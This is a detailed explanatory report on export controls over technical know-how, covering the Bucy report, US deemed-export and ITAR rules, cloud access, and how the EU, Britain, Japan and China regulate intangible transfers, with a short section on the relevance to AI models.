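# Export Controls on Know-How: Intangible Transfers, Deemed Exports and Published Research

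## What export controls are and how they came to cover know-how

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or people, or for certain uses. Governments use them chiefly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from adversaries, and sometimes to put pressure on states whose conduct they oppose. Controlled goods include missile parts, machine tools and advanced computer chips. An engineer may also need a license to explain a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign client by telephone, just as a firm may need one to ship the machinery. Specialists call the telephone conversation an intangible technology transfer because it passes on controlled knowledge without a physical shipment.

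### Lists, licenses and end uses

A control list is an official catalogue of the items that need permission for export. An entry often covers an item only if its performance passes a set threshold. The American list of the mid-1980s ran to 128 pages and 240 entries, according to the National Academies' 1987 study *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. One entry covered pulse modulators, a kind of electrical equipment, with a peak power above 20 megawatts. Each entry on today's American list has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), along with a description of the item and the reason for controlling it.

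A toolmaker who wants to sell a listed high-precision lathe to a car-parts factory abroad checks whether that destination requires a license, which is the government's permission to export. If it does, the toolmaker applies to the Commerce Department. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and departments can escalate a dispute through three levels of committee to the President.

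Many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. *Roundtable XXIV-8* (Epstein, Link and colleagues, 2022), a discussion among historians of a book on export controls, gives the example of GPS satellite navigation, which guides both Uber drivers and missiles.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer plans to do with an item, whether or not the item is on the control list. A seller can ship an ordinary laptop to most buyers abroad without a license, but may need one if the buyer is a laboratory that designs missiles, and officials may refuse it. The US government expanded these "catch-all" controls under President George H. W. Bush, when officials became less concerned with the Soviet bloc and more concerned with the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

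All of these controls share a weakness that American law calls foreign availability. If a buyer can get a comparable item from a non-American source in sufficient quantity, the control costs American firms a sale without stopping the buyer. Since 1969, Congress has told officials to take this into account. The problem is worse for written knowledge, because a single source can supply everybody.

### From goods to technical data

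Attempts to keep technology at home are older than the United States. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and several prominent Americans, with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, tried to get around the ban. Before 1940, the United States had no legal way to stop peacetime exports of militarily useful goods or information, so American firms could sell almost anything to Germany, Italy or Japan until war was close.

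In July 1940 Congress gave the President power to restrict exports of military equipment and munitions, and of the machinery, tools and materials for making or servicing them. The list covered only physical things. Two years later Congress added knowledge by extending the power to "any articles, technical data, materials or supplies", according to the Congressional Research Service. In the roundtable, the historian Jessica Wang points to the Espionage Act of 1917 as an early case of treating information as something that could be exported.

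Congress regarded the wartime controls as temporary and renewed them for short periods. The Export Control Act of 1949 extended them into peacetime. By then Congress was concerned about the Soviet Union, and it remembered that Japan had armed itself partly with American goods. The act gave the executive branch broad authority to decide which products or technical data needed a license. It also exempted the rule-making from the usual provisions for public comment and made judicial review less likely. Congress extended the act, largely unamended, for almost twenty years, so officials decided, with little outside scrutiny, what "technical data" meant in practice. By the 1980s their definition covered any information that someone could use to design, produce, operate or reconstruct an article, including blueprints and spoken advice.

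In 1949 the United States and its allies also set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate their controls on exports to communist countries. The members never fully agreed about controlling knowledge, and in some countries the law allowed the government to control products but not data.

### The Bucy report

Détente loosened the system. In 1969 Congress replaced the 1949 law with an Export Administration Act that favored more trade with the Soviet bloc, and over the following years the United States and its allies approved the export of major automotive and semiconductor plants to the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's director of research and engineering asked the Defense Science Board, an advisory body, what technology exports meant for American defense. The board appointed a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Four panels of industry and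 government specialists looked at airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (mostly computer chips). Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state panel. The task force's report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report.

Bucy and his colleagues started from the difference between owning a product and being able to make it. A country that learns to design and build jet engines, instead of just buying one, can make as many as it likes and then improve on them. The task force therefore held that design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things", mattered more than anything else on the control list. It doubted that buyers could recover this detail by taking products apart, and it thought a finished product should be controlled only for what it let its owner do. It made exceptions for "keystone" equipment,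 the one special machine that completes a production line, and for products that came with extensive instruction in their use or repair.

The panels ranked 17 ways of transferring know-how, and the order follows how much work the supplier does. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, came first. Joint ventures, technical exchanges with continuing contact, and training were near the top. Engineering documents came seventh, below all of these. Sales of products without operating data came fourteenth, and trade exhibits came last. Licensing a design appears three times: second if the seller adds extensive teaching, ninth if the seller passes on know-how without the teaching, and thirteenth if the buyer gets only the legal right to produce. The task force concluded that officials should ask how much know-how a deal actually transfers, because the name of the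 deal reveals little.

Active contact works because the receiver can ask for specific information, apply it, run into a new problem and ask again, normally over several years. The receiver also needs a clear, funded goal, a few people already competent in the field, and suppliers who can provide parts and instruments. The task force believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all three.

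Know-how cannot be taken back once released, which undercut the safeguards officials had come to rely on. Exporters of large computers to communist countries, for example, sometimes had to keep staff on site and file detailed monthly reports on how the customer used the machine. The task force doubted that even these measures would reliably catch misuse. It dismissed such safeguards as irrelevant to know-how, since an exporter cannot monitor what an engineer has learned in the same way.

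On this view, a control can only delay the receiving country's progress. When two countries are advancing along the same path in small steps, the gap between them narrows regardless of controls, because the follower gains from its own efforts and from the general spread of ideas. When the leader has made a sudden jump, few people understand the crucial elements, so secrecy lasts longer. The task force wanted the government to deny exports that would give the receiver such a jump and to consider allowing those that offered only a small step. It also wanted a much shorter list of controlled products so that officials could focus on the transfers that mattered, since it judged that they were concentrating on the less important ones.

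The reasoning is clear, but the evidence is thin. The panels graded each mechanism as high, medium or low from their own experience, without measuring what any transfer had achieved. The task force conceded that the ranking was arbitrary but gave some weight to the close agreement among the four panels. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among independent observers, because all four panels drew on the same circle of American manufacturers and officials. The task force also studied only dealings by industrial firms, not the scientific exchanges then under way between the two governments. By 1983, Bucy no longer spoke for his industry. Other semiconductor executives were by then attacking the whole system of export controls, as Stefan Link notes in the roundtable.

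There is better evidence for its influence than for its accuracy. The roundtable discusses a history by Daniels and Krige, *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*. On Link's reading of the book, American officials in the late 1970s came to worry more about person-to-person technical help than about sales of machines, and they began to watch foreign scientists' visits to American universities. The Export Administration Act of 1979 tightened control over technologies with a clear military application and lifted controls on much else, roughly the trade-off Bucy had proposed.

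### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The task force's ranking rests on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, though its members did not name it. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, such as a formula, a drawing or a computer program. Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is skill that people acquire through practice and contact, and documents do not fully convey it. A bread recipe gives the quantities and the oven temperature, but a baker learns to feel when the dough is ready by handling a lot of it, preferably next to someone who already knows. Factories depend on tacit knowledge, and often no single worker has all of it. The airframe and instrument panels used "corporate memory" to mean what a whole organization knows how to do.

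Explicit and tacit knowledge need different controls. Anyone can easily copy a document, so a control on explicit knowledge may fail at the first leak. Tacit knowledge spreads slowly and mostly through people, so a government can regulate visits, training and employment, and the owner has some protection even without a law. The task force thought hard-won manufacturing detail was unlikely to leak by accident. How much a know-how control can add depends a good deal on how much of the technology is tacit.

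### The law today

Congress let the 1979 act lapse repeatedly, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for most of the period from 1994 to 2018. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, is now the statute for dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In August 2025 Congress amended the act to make BIS report each year on its licensing for certain countries and end users, as Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) describes. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) attributes slower license processing since then partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

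The State Department controls exports of military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The National Academies date these regulations to 1954; their present legal basis is the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The ITAR cover "defense services" as well as weapons, and a defense service can consist entirely of help or training. For example, after a Chinese rocket carrying one of the satellite maker Loral's commercial satellites crashed in 1996, Loral's engineers worked with the Chinese to find the cause. The US government alleged that their help could improve Chinese missiles, and Loral settled for $20 million.

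Under American rules, telling a foreign person about controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The reasoning is that such knowledge "can readily be transported abroad", as the Deemed Export Advisory Committee put it in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007). The rules mostly do not apply to published information or to fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

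### Why the precedent comes up for AI

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research, from proposing ideas to running experiments. Such a system has no physical form, so a customs officer cannot stop it, and it is valuable less for any one product than for speeding the development of other technologies. Know-how is an older example of such a capability. The Defense Science Board wrote that whoever receives it gains "a competence which serves as a base for many subsequent gains". The US government has already applied export restrictions to AI models. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because of a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from them. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration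 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The ranking by Bucy's task force fits AI imperfectly. It puts applied research well below manufacturing know-how, but research is what these systems would automate. It also separates handing over a finished product, which teaches the recipient little, from sustained contact with experts, which teaches a great deal. An AI model resembles both. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a file that anyone can copy, but a person who runs the model can ask it questions, try out the answers and ask more, much as recipients of technology in the 1970s did with visiting engineers.

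The law and the facts both bear on whether lists and licenses can slow the spread of such a capability, for how long, and with how much harm to ordinary research. Statutes and court rulings determine how much know-how a government may control and where the freedom to publish and teach begins. License records and audits show how often officials use the power and how carefully they check. The evidence on effects comes mainly from histories of particular technologies. Alex Wellerstein, another of the historians in the roundtable, considers it impossible to say with confidence whether export controls achieved their aims, because nobody can observe the Cold War without them. Even so, cases where know-how spread despite controls, or failed to spread without any, can narrow the range of plausible answers.

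## When showing, telling or teaching counts as an export

Under the EAR, an American company that wants to explain something technical to a foreigner normally needs a license only if four conditions are met. The information must be technology that the control list covers, the explanation must count as a "release" in the legal sense, the recipient must be a "foreign person", and sending the same information to the country the rules treat as hers must require a license.

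Suppose a California chip firm hires an engineer who was born in Iran and is now a Canadian citizen. She lives in the United States on a temporary work visa and will help run the manufacturing process for a chip on the control list. Whether the firm may teach her that process depends on which set of rules covers the chip.

### Is the information controlled technology?

Much of what engineers discuss is not technology in the legal sense. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reproduces the EAR definition: information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including a conversation, a formula, a blueprint or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*,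 a part of the EAR, almost none of the rules apply to information outside this definition. Separate exemptions cover published information and fundamental research.

"Use" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS reads the "and" literally. An entry that controls technology for the "use" of a machine therefore applies only to information that serves all six activities, as BIS confirmed in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It doesn't cover a lesson only in operating the machine. Other entries list the activities separately, joined by "or", and these cover a lesson in any one of the listed activities.

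Most entries on the list also cover only the technology "required" for the listed item, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that puts the item on the list. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains this with an imaginary product that needs a license if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Techniques A, B and C can produce a version that runs at 399 megahertz at most, and adding D and E makes it possible to reach 400. Only D and E are "required" technology. The chip firm could therefore teach its new engineer A, B and C without falling under the entry for the faster product. Technology required for a listed product stays controlled even when someone applies it to a lesser one, so the firm could not avoid the controls on D and E by using them on a slower chip.

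The same logic applies to modifications. When a company adapts a civil aircraft switch for a military aircraft, the know-how common to both switches stays under the lenient civil entry, and only the additional know-how moves to the military one. This is close to what the Bucy task force wanted, because it controls the step that gives the receiver something new. But real processes seldom divide into five separable techniques, as the one in the 400-megahertz example does, and an engineer may gain the last few megahertz through small adjustments to the first three. Exporters usually have to judge for themselves which know-how is controlled. BIS tried to define "peculiarly responsible" in more detail in 2015, but dropped the draft after twelve commenters objected that it was confusing and would greatly expand the controls.

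Suppose, then, that the engineer will work on technique D.

### Has anyone released it?

Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code to her, or when people exchange the technology with her in speech or writing. The inspection need not be visual, since someone can also learn from the sound or feel of a machine. Keeping controlled technology where a foreign person could reach it is not an export to her.

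BIS adopted the present wording in its 2016 rule. The older text had counted "visual inspection" of American equipment and facilities, which could suggest that every factory tour was an export. BIS explained that a visitor who sees a machine briefly does not necessarily learn how to build it, and that not everything visible about a machine is technology. Nor did BIS count potential access as a release, since by definition it reveals nothing. If the engineer's badge opens the room where the firm keeps its process recipes, the release comes when she reads a recipe or a colleague talks her through it. Three commenters wanted BIS to write that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology, but BIS thought the meaning was already clear.

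How much a visual inspection reveals still depends on who is looking. BIS changed "gleaned" to "revealed" in its definition of technology after a commenter pointed out that "gleaned" made the law depend on the viewer's ability, which nobody can measure. "Revealed" sounds more objective, but a process engineer can still interpret a pressure gauge and a sequence of valves that would mean nothing to an accountant on the same tour.

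BIS's 2015 draft included a third kind of release, in which Americans abroad apply knowledge they acquired in the United States in a way that reveals technology to foreigners. BIS left this out of the final rule because it judged that inspection and exchange already covered the case. A person who uses her know-how for a foreign client without revealing it has therefore not released it, though other rules deal with any help she gives the client.

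### Source code, encrypted files and passwords

Inside the United States, the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read, and object code is the version that the machine runs. In its 2016 rule, BIS kept its practice of treating source code as technology for this purpose. The likely reason is that someone who reads source code can learn how the program works and then change it, while someone who only runs the object code learns mostly what it does. The engineer may therefore run a listed chip-design program at her desk in California without a deemed export, but the firm must work through the remaining questions before it shows her the source code. Emailing the object code to a foreign country is still an ordinary export of software. Encryption software has a separate definition of export,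 which covers sending it out of the country or handing it to a foreign embassy or affiliate inside the United States.

Cloud storage raised the question of whether a file can be exported without anyone abroad receiving its contents. Before 2016, a user who saved controlled data to a server abroad had exported it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. BIS now excludes unclassified technology and software from the definition of export if the sender secures the file with end-to-end encryption that meets a federal standard, or with protection at least as strong. The sender must also not intentionally store the file in certain countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Data that only passes through such a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

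"End-to-end" here means that the data must stay encrypted from the sender, or the sender's security boundary within one country, to the recipient or the recipient's boundary, and that nobody else may have the means to decrypt it. A company can decrypt and re-encrypt files within its boundary, for example to scan them for viruses. Encryption does not meet this definition if a cloud provider holds the decryption keys, even if none of its employees opens a file.

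Anyone who uses a password or decryption key to release technology, to himself or to someone else, needs the same authorization as for exporting it, even if he did not know it was controlled. Someone who only hands over the password or key needs authorization if he knows that an unauthorized release will follow. BIS wanted to make clear that when a thief breaks into a database, the thief, not the company that stored the data, has caused the release. The company would share responsibility if it had conspired with the thief or had known what he was going to do.

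### Which country counts?

Almost any foreigner in the United States is a foreign person under the EAR. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* lists tourists, students, scholars, salespeople, sailors and diplomats. The exceptions are permanent residents, people with refugee status or asylum, and anyone who has become a citizen. If the engineer had a green card, the firm could end its deemed-export analysis here.

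Since she does not, her country is the one where she most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency, which is Canada. Her birthplace does not decide this, and she would count as Canadian even if she had kept an Iranian passport. BIS gives the example of an Indian who becomes a British citizen without giving up Indian citizenship. Releases to that person count as releases to Britain, as do releases to an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain, even on a visit to Germany.

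The test is easy for an employer to apply, and it doesn't count a person's former country against them. But it is a crude measure of risk, because the order in which someone acquired two passports reveals little about their loyalties. If a person's status is uncertain, for example because something suggests involvement with a missile or nuclear program, BIS instead looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person is more closely connected to. Employers can also have trouble with the test. Four commenters on the 2015 draft raised such problems, particularly how an American employer can tell whether someone is a "permanent resident" of a foreign country. BIS agreed that the concern was valid but postponed an answer.

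### Would that country need a license?

To answer the last question, the firm treats the conversation in California as if it were sending the same information to Canada. Most listed chip technology needs no license for Canada, so the engineer can normally start work on technique D at once. The firm would need a license to give the same training to a colleague with only Iranian citizenship, and BIS would review the application under its policy for exports to Iran. The advanced-chip controls BIS introduced in 2022 are an exception, because they exempt deemed exports.

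BIS does not require a license to employ the Iranian colleague, but the firm must get one before it shares the controlled technology with him. To justify the rule, BIS argues, much as the Bucy task force did about active contact, that no way of disclosing design know-how works better than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

Under guidelines in BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, employers applying for a license submit a résumé with the person's place of birth, education, jobs and military service, and an explanation of any gaps. They also describe the exact work and the technology it involves, and enter a value for the transfer, usually a nominal one dollar. The standard conditions limit the license to two years and to the minimum the person needs for the job. An older set of conditions for chip technology stopped at the 65-nanometer generation of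 manufacturing and ruled out access to the technology of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns. Such conditions let the government approve a person for only part of a process, which it cannot easily do with a machine.

A person's employer can also matter more than their nationality. BIS gives the example of an Indian national on sabbatical from an organization on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American items. Because he still works for the organization, training him counts as a transfer to it and requires a license, even if the technology could otherwise go to India without one. If he had left the organization permanently, the ordinary rule for India would apply.

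The rule also applies abroad. Suppose the chip firm shares technique D with a partner in Germany, and the engineer takes a job there. If the partner shows her the technique, that could be a "deemed reexport" from Germany to Canada. It is not one if the partner is authorized to hold the technology and knows that her most recent country could have received it from the United States without a license. Canada could have, so the partner can show her the technique without making a deemed reexport.

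The partner has further options for other employees. One covers regular employees who are citizens only of close American allies. Another covers employees of any nationality, if the partner has procedures against diversion and meets one of several further conditions, such as a security clearance from the host government. The partner can also screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under an American arms embargo, such as regular travel there, a residence, a salary or business relationships. Nationality alone does not bar an employee from access, but these contacts create a presumption of risk. This is arguably a better test than the date on a passport, because it considers what people do. An American employer whose foreign engineer fails the country test at home cannot use this screening and has to apply for a license or find an exception.

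### Running software in the cloud

A release requires that someone learn something. With cloud computing, a customer abroad can use a powerful computer or program in the United States without learning how either works. BIS has dealt with this mostly in letters to companies and others who inquired.

In reply to an inquiry about firms that rent out computing capacity, BIS (2009) concluded that providing the capacity is a service that the EAR do not cover. A successor opinion, listed in BIS's index *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (January 11, 2011), held that a cloud provider does not need deemed export licenses for the foreign computer staff who look after servers holding its customers' data. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), both opinions place responsibility on the user who puts controlled data on the system.

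In 2014 an inquirer asked about online stores where customers use a program on the seller's servers without downloading it. BIS (2014) extended its earlier reasoning to these stores. DeButts (2014) summarizes the opinion as holding that letting customers use controlled software only in the cloud does not export it to them. A foreign customer can therefore use every function of a program that the seller would need a license to send him.

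Not all export lawyers were persuaded. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the reasoning of the 2009 letter somewhat at odds with the usual concepts of export law. When the 2014 opinion came out, the blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server and uses it just as if it were installed on his own machine. Whether this is a gap in the law depends on what the control is for. If the government wants to stop a rival from learning to write such software, the customer has gained little, since he has seen neither the source code nor the object code. But if it wants to stop the rival from using the software, say to design a missile, remote access gives him nearly all that the control was meant to deny.

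The opinions also offer only narrow support. Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the first two covered a limited range of scenarios and left users responsible for compliance. BIS wrote all three to answer particular questions, not as regulations. They also concern the use of a computer or program, so they do not cover a service that displays controlled technology to a foreign customer, because that display is a written exchange like any other.

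The principle behind the letters has firmer support in the 2016 rule, which went through public comment. In that rule, BIS stated that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions: a ban on servicing items involved in a violation, and a control on certain help by Americans.

### Military technology under the ITAR

If the chip firm also makes parts for missiles, the State Department's rules, the ITAR, apply to that work and change the engineer's position. They cover "technical data", which eCFR's *Technical data* defines as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify defense articles. Showing technical data to a foreign person in the United States is again an export, but under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50* it is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. *22 C.F.R. § 120.51* applies the same test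 to releases abroad.

If the engineer was ever an Iranian citizen, showing her the missile data is therefore an export to Iran as well as to Canada, even if she has renounced her Iranian citizenship. The State Department prohibits such exports to Iran, and Mississippi State University's *Are foreign nationals who are citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea*, a page of advice for its researchers, warns that the government would not grant a license. But someone born in Tehran to foreign parents may never have held Iranian citizenship, so the firm has to ask about the engineer's citizenship history and not just where she was born.

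The same woman can thus count as Canadian under one test and Iranian under the other. Organizations that do both kinds of work have to apply both tests, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* sets them side by side for its staff. The ITAR test makes it harder for a hostile government to gain access through someone with a newly acquired passport. It also shuts out people who left such a country as small children and have no remaining ties to it, including citizens of America's closest allies.

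The ITAR also go further than the EAR in controlling help, which was the issue in the Loral case. eCFR's *Defense service* lists assistance and training, in the United States or abroad, separately from furnishing technical data. An American who coaches a foreign team in missile design can therefore provide a defense service even if every fact she teaches comes from a public library, because the law controls her work in selecting, explaining and applying those facts. Similarly, the chip firm may need approval to train the engineer to test a missile component, even if no one shows her a restricted document.

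The two regimes' rules on storage have converged. The State Department added a provision for encrypted data in December 2019, three years after BIS did, and its definition of passwords and keys is very similar to BIS's (Code of Federal Regulations, *Access Information*, 2022).

### Help that transfers no secrets

The EAR control assistance only for the most dangerous purposes, but those controls are broad. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (section 744.6) forbids US persons without a license to "support" work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, with some variation by country, or on plants that make certain ingredients of chemical weapons. Since January 2021 the ban has also covered support for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries, under a power that Congress granted in 2018. Support includes any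 contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist any of these ends. The ban applies even if no American item or secret is involved, as BIS points out in a proposed rule, *End use and end user based export controls*.

Section 744.6 does not carry over the exclusion for published material and fundamental research to its weapons and military intelligence controls, so sharing even published information can require a license. A chemist who knowingly guided a foreign nerve gas program through the open literature would need a license, and BIS would refuse one if the help made a material contribution. BIS can also notify a particular person or company that an activity needs a license. The notice may be oral, with a written one to follow within two working days.

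BIS has also used section 744.6 to control help with advanced chips. Under rules it issued in October 2022 and later amended, US persons need a license to ship, install or repair certain equipment for advanced chip plants in China and other embargoed countries, even if the equipment is foreign and otherwise outside the EAR. This control is less strict, exempting published information, fundamental research and clerical work. It also exempts individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, unless a parent company from China or a similar country owns a majority.

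Under this section, anyone physically in the United States is a US person, so the engineer counts as one when she helps someone else, even though she is a foreign person when her firm teaches her something. Her work for the California firm falls within the exemption. Freelance trips during her holidays to repair equipment at an advanced Chinese chip plant might require a license if she was acting as a US person at the time. That is easier to establish for a citizen or green-card holder than for a visa holder who has left the country.

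Controls on assistance cover some of what the definition of release misses, since they apply to people who use what they know without passing it on. To enforce the weapons controls, however, an official generally has to show what the helper knew about the purpose of the work, which is harder than showing that she sent a file.

Nuclear assistance falls under separate rules, 10 CFR Part 810, which the Energy Department administers under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. They cover technology and assistance connected with the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. An American reactor engineer who advises a foreign plant needs the department's authorization. For many friendly countries the regulation itself grants this in advance, and for others the engineer or her employer has to apply. BIS defers to the Energy Department where Part 810 already requires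 authorization. Part 810 does not cover ordinary chip manufacturing, so the California firm would need to consider it only if it moved its engineer to work on reactors or fuel.

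## How other countries control the transfer of know-how

The American deemed export rule treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Britain, Japan and the European Union also control know-how, but their export laws depend on other facts, such as where the recipient is, whether the recipient has settled in the country, or how the knowledge is meant to be used.

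Suppose a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen on a Chinese government scholarship joins a university project on casting jet engine blades as single crystals of metal, which withstand heat better than ordinary castings. The process is on all four systems' control lists. A company pays for the work and forbids publication, so the exemptions for open research do not apply. An American university would need a license before showing her the process.

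### A shared list

The lists are similar because governments negotiate them together through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a successor to CoCom. It dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). China does not participate. The arrangement does not bind its members, and each writes the agreed list into its own law.

The list has a general note on technology. Like the American rules, it controls only technology "required" for a listed item, regardless of the product that technology is then used for. The note exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information necessary for a patent application.

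The European exemption for "basic scientific research" is narrower than the American one for "fundamental research". It covers work done mainly to learn the principles behind phenomena rather than for a specific practical aim. The American exemption depends on whether researchers are free to publish, so it can cover applied engineering. If the company lifted its ban on publication, the blade project might qualify in the United States. In Europe it probably would not, because better blades are a practical aim, and the know-how would stay controlled until the team published it.

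The note does not define when a conversation becomes an export. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) calls control over such transfers critical to the credibility of members' export control systems and urges members to make their requirements clear and precise, but it leaves each government to decide when a transfer counts as an export. The text began as an American proposal, according to a Council of the EU paper (2005), which also reported that member states were still having difficulty applying the EU's own rule on electronic transfers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar body for nuclear exports, endorsed its own voluntary advice on intangible transfers in July 2025, almost twenty years after the Wassenaar text, according to its page *Good Practices*.

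### The European Union: where the recipient is

According to SIPRI, the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, adopts and expands on the Wassenaar standards and makes them directly applicable law in every member state. A laboratory in Munich exports technology if it emails a listed process to someone outside the EU, describes it to them by telephone, or lets them open the file on a server. The regulation has no general rule based on the recipient's nationality, so a professor who shows the blade process to the Chinese student in Munich has not exported it. But the university needs authorization before the student opens the files from Shanghai during a holiday.

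The regulation also covers technical assistance, which includes training and advice. This control can apply to a lesson inside the Union if the learner lives elsewhere and is only there temporarily. It applies only if officials have told the university, or the university knows, that the work may serve weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. A student who moves to Munich for four years has arguably become a resident, so the control could apply to teaching a scholar who visits for a month but not to teaching her.

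Universities have to decide for themselves which projects count as basic research. That question had already reached the Dutch courts under the EU's previous regulation, in a case about influenza. To help universities, the European Commission issued *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which the University of Liège's *Publication of the EU ICP Guidance for research involving dual-use items* describes as meant to help research organizations set up or review their internal procedures. It is a recommendation, so universities have no legal duty to follow it.

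### Britain: location for exports, nationality for visas

Britain kept much of the EU's approach when it left. An intangible transfer occurs when someone based overseas gets access to the technology electronically, according to the trade body IOE&IT's *Export control compliance experts answer your questions on intangible technology transfers*. Teaching someone inside Britain normally needs no export license. The main exception is that a license can be necessary if the teacher knows or suspects that someone will use the knowledge abroad for weapons of mass destruction.

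Export law would therefore let a British university teach the Chinese student, but she may not be able to get a visa. The Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers to get a certificate before they can study or work in sensitive fields, including much of engineering and materials science. Officials review the applicant and the proposed research to decide whether the knowledge could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other friendly countries are exempt.

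ATAS is broader than the American rule in that it depends on the field of study rather than a list of technologies, so a student may need a certificate even for work she intends to publish. It is also cruder, because the check happens once, before she arrives. An American license can allow her to learn only part of a process, whereas a British official mostly has to decide whether to admit her to the project at all.

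### Japan: from residence to influence

Japan used to base its controls on residence because people without a home in Japan are more likely to go abroad, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Expanding application of deemed export*. Teaching a non-resident therefore required a license. Foreigners became residents after six months in Japan, or when they took a job at a Japanese workplace, and the rule then no longer covered them, however close their ties to a foreign government, according to TIMEWELL, a vendor that advises on export compliance. The Chinese student's university would have needed a license in October but not the following May.

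In May 2022 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, METI, closed this gap. Teaching a resident now counts as teaching a non-resident if the resident is under a non-resident's significant influence. There are three "specific categories" of such people:

- those who work for a foreign government or foreign organization under an employment or similar contract
- those who receive large personal benefits from a foreign government, which the rules set at a quarter or more of their annual income
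- those who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

Tokyo Metropolitan University's *特定類型アプローチとは* (2022), a bilingual explanation of the change, gives the example of a researcher in a foreign government's recruitment program who personally receives large research funds or living expenses. Money paid to the researcher's university or laboratory does not count. The student's scholarship would probably put her in the same category, so her university would still need a license after her first six months. The rule would also cover a Japanese professor with a similar arrangement.

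The specific categories address the risk of foreign influence more directly than nationality does, but they are harder to check. METI requires the organization sharing the technology to find out whether the recipient falls into one. Kyushu University, for example, uses a *Confirmation Letter on the Applicability of the Specific Categories* (2022) for this purpose. People acting on secret instructions are unlikely to declare them, though a student on a scholarship has little reason to hide the funding.

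Suppose the student had become a Canadian citizen before she applied but kept the scholarship. The American university could teach her the process without a license, because the technology can be exported to Canada without one. In Britain she would not need an ATAS certificate. In Japan the scholarship would still trigger the control. In Munich nothing would change, because her nationality did not matter there.

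Universities operate under all of these systems and still admit foreign students, so all of them are feasible. The comparison does not show which works best, because that would require counting the harmful transfers each system prevented, and successful transfers tend to stay hidden. The countries also differ in what they have to protect and in who wants to study there. Each country's controls also affect the others, since a student whom Britain turns away may learn the same process in Munich.

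### China's catalogue

China now uses export controls to keep its own technology at home. Its main instrument for know-how is a two-part catalogue, translated in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The first part lists technologies that nobody may export, and the longer second part lists those that need a license. The government first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and, most recently, July 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

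Some entries on China's list, such as supercomputers, drones and quantum cryptography, would look familiar to an American official. Less familiar entries in CSET's translation include software for grading exam papers in Chinese, an operation on the neck of the femur, and techniques for mounting ancient paintings. The stated grounds for restriction include national security, the public interest and public morality. The 2025 revision removed traditional building techniques and added know-how for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium. CSET takes the battery entries as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in these technologies. Bucy's task force also wanted to protect a lead, but for military reasons.

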